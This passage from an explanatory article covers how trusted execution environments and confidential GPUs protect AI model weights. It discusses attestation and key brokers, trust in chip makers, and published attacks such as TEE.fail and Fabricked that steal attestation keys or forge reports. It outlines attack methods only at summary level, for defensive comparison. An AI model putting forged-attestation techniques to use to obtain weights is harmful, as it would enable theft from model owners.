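Permission also expires, and a virtual machine that doesn't renew it on time has to stop serving the model and erase the key. The company could therefore cut off a customer who broke the contract, as long as the software and hardware work as intended. Expiry wouldn't affect a thief who had already copied the decrypted weights.

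OPAQUE published 91 tests with the standard, and its own software passes them all. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out that this proves little about security. The tests use made-up certificates and never verify a GPU's signature, and the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload as one ordinary program with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has also tried the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Siddique describes the public tests as a "reference self-test, not independent certification".

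Even a thorough test of the standard would leave two gaps. If the approved software contains a function that exports the weights, attestation would confirm only that the approved software, including that function, is running. And if an attacker extracts a signing key from a chip, the broker can't distinguish the attacker's signatures from the chip's own.

### What is in use

Customers can already rent this kind of protection. The tests by Biderman and colleagues and by Wang, Waqas and Smith used confidential H100s from Azure and Google Cloud. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google announced in May 2025 that it would offer confidential H100 nodes in its cluster service. For companies that want to run other people's models in their own data centres, Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives a reference design in which a key broker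 releases the model's key after attestation.

Amazon's Nitro system doesn't encrypt memory, and customers have to trust Amazon, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

A valid attestation report does not always mean that the whole model is protected. Chutes, a company that runs models for customers, puts its GPUs inside the TEE but warns that other services leave them outside. In those services, the processor still produces a valid report, but anyone who controls the machine can read the weights and activations on the GPU. In effect, these services split the model between trusted and untrusted hardware without disguising the matrices they expose. Customers can avoid this by checking that the attestation also covers the GPU.

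Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia and OPAQUE all offer protection for whole models. The splits covered so far come from research papers, and it is unclear whether any company uses one commercially. Confidential GPUs are available, but that doesn't mean the leading AI developers use them for their own most valuable models.

### Depending on the chip maker

Many machines lack the trusted hardware needed to run a whole model. Biderman and colleagues describe the H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing, so a bank with older GPUs would have to replace them. It would also need a processor with a suitable TEE.

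The owner also has to trust the companies that make the chips. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists what this means for AMD's TEE. The owner assumes that:

- AMD's manufacturing process has not put a backdoor in the chip;
- AMD keeps its root keys secret and issues genuine certificates;
- the software on the chip's security processor has no exploitable flaws.

With a confidential GPU, the owner has to make similar assumptions about Nvidia, and outsiders can't easily check them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* works out how the GPU's protection operates by examining the software, because Nvidia's official documents cover many details only briefly.

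A government could also force a company to cooperate. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for their processors, which a US agency could then demand in secret, but admits that this is speculation. Splitting the model removes the need to trust the GPU's maker, but if the protected part runs in a TEE on the main processor, the owner still has to trust that processor's maker.

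### Attacks on server TEEs

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and then TEE.fail (summarised in Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Two more attacks, which need only software, followed in 2026. One is Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, which Tom's Hardware reported on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the other.

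| Attack | What it exposed | Access needed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Data inside Intel SGX, which the attacker could both read and change | Physical access to a server with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | The key that signs an SGX machine's attestation reports | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Physical access and control of the operating system; works on newer servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |
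| Fabricked | The memory of AMD confidential virtual machines; forged attestation reports | Control of the host's software | None |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | The root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan chips | Software only | None |

A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one server. If the bank's administrator extracts such a key from one machine, they can sign a report stating that an ordinary computer is a genuine TEE with approved software. The company's key broker then finds the signature valid and sends the model's decryption key. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of forgery with Intel's TDX. They also passed off a confidential GPU in another computer as their own while running GPU workloads without protection. A broker that accepts any genuine Intel processor could therefore give away models that never ran on the bank's server.

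The chip makers say they never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel said this about WireTap and Battering RAM, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the same about the later attack of that name. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* quotes Intel as saying its memory encryption gives only "limited confidentiality protection" against someone with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from a team that included researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham.

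AMD does sometimes fix such problems anyway. It released updates in December 2025 for another attack that required physical access, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The weakness behind TEE.fail lies in the circuit that encrypts memory, so an update can't repair it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a real fix would require new hardware.

Until then, owners have to rely on guarded buildings. The Hacker News (2025) reports advice to keep servers in secure places and use cloud providers with independent physical security. But owners also need to know where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a key broker accept only processors at verified locations, or even only particular processors from a list. The Ritual engineer writes that Azure's attestation includes a Microsoft signature showing that the machine is in Azure. Google's ordinary confidential virtual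 machines had no such signature when the post appeared, so a machine in somebody's basement could produce the same report.

Guards can't stop attacks that need only software. Updates can close some flaws, but they may not help once an attacker has a chip's root secret. Someone who controls the host can also get information without breaking the encryption. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, a tool that traces which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says that such side channels fall outside the protection it promises for its own TEE, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secrets. The Unmitigated Risk timeline also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used a side channel to extract model weights.

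### The two approaches in four settings

| Setting | For putting the whole model inside | For splitting, or against relying on the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | All the weights are protected from a hostile operating system, and text generation slows by less than 5% in TZ-LLM | The phone's maker has to support it, and the model needs gigabytes of memory, while a split can use a small core |
| Customer's server | A confidential GPU runs the model at nearly full speed and exposes no weights | The customer can physically attack the TEE, or may have only older GPUs |
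| Rented cloud | Guards make physical attacks difficult, and the same TEE protects users' prompts | Software attacks such as Fabricked need no physical access |
| Developer's data centre | An intruder with an administrator's password can't simply copy the weights from memory | Training slows by 10% or more, and engineers lose some of their diagnostic tools |

If the model runs on the customer's server, the choice depends on how far the company trusts the customer. A bank has a reputation and a contract to protect, so it may never try a $1,000 attack on its own machine. If the company fears that the bank might, the company would have to split the model, keep the core on its own server, and accept the network delay.

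In a rented cloud, a split on one machine still makes sense if the provider offers TEEs but no confidential GPUs. If the provider offers both, the split has no obvious advantage. Both designs fail if the processor's TEE fails, and the split also gives the provider permanent access to the exposed part of the model.

A developer's own data centre has guards, and the developer knows which machines are inside, so forged attestation reports from elsewhere should be easier to reject. The remaining danger is an intruder who controls the host's software and knows of a flaw like the one behind Fabricked. Splitting the model would contain such a breach only if the developer put the parts on separately managed machines.
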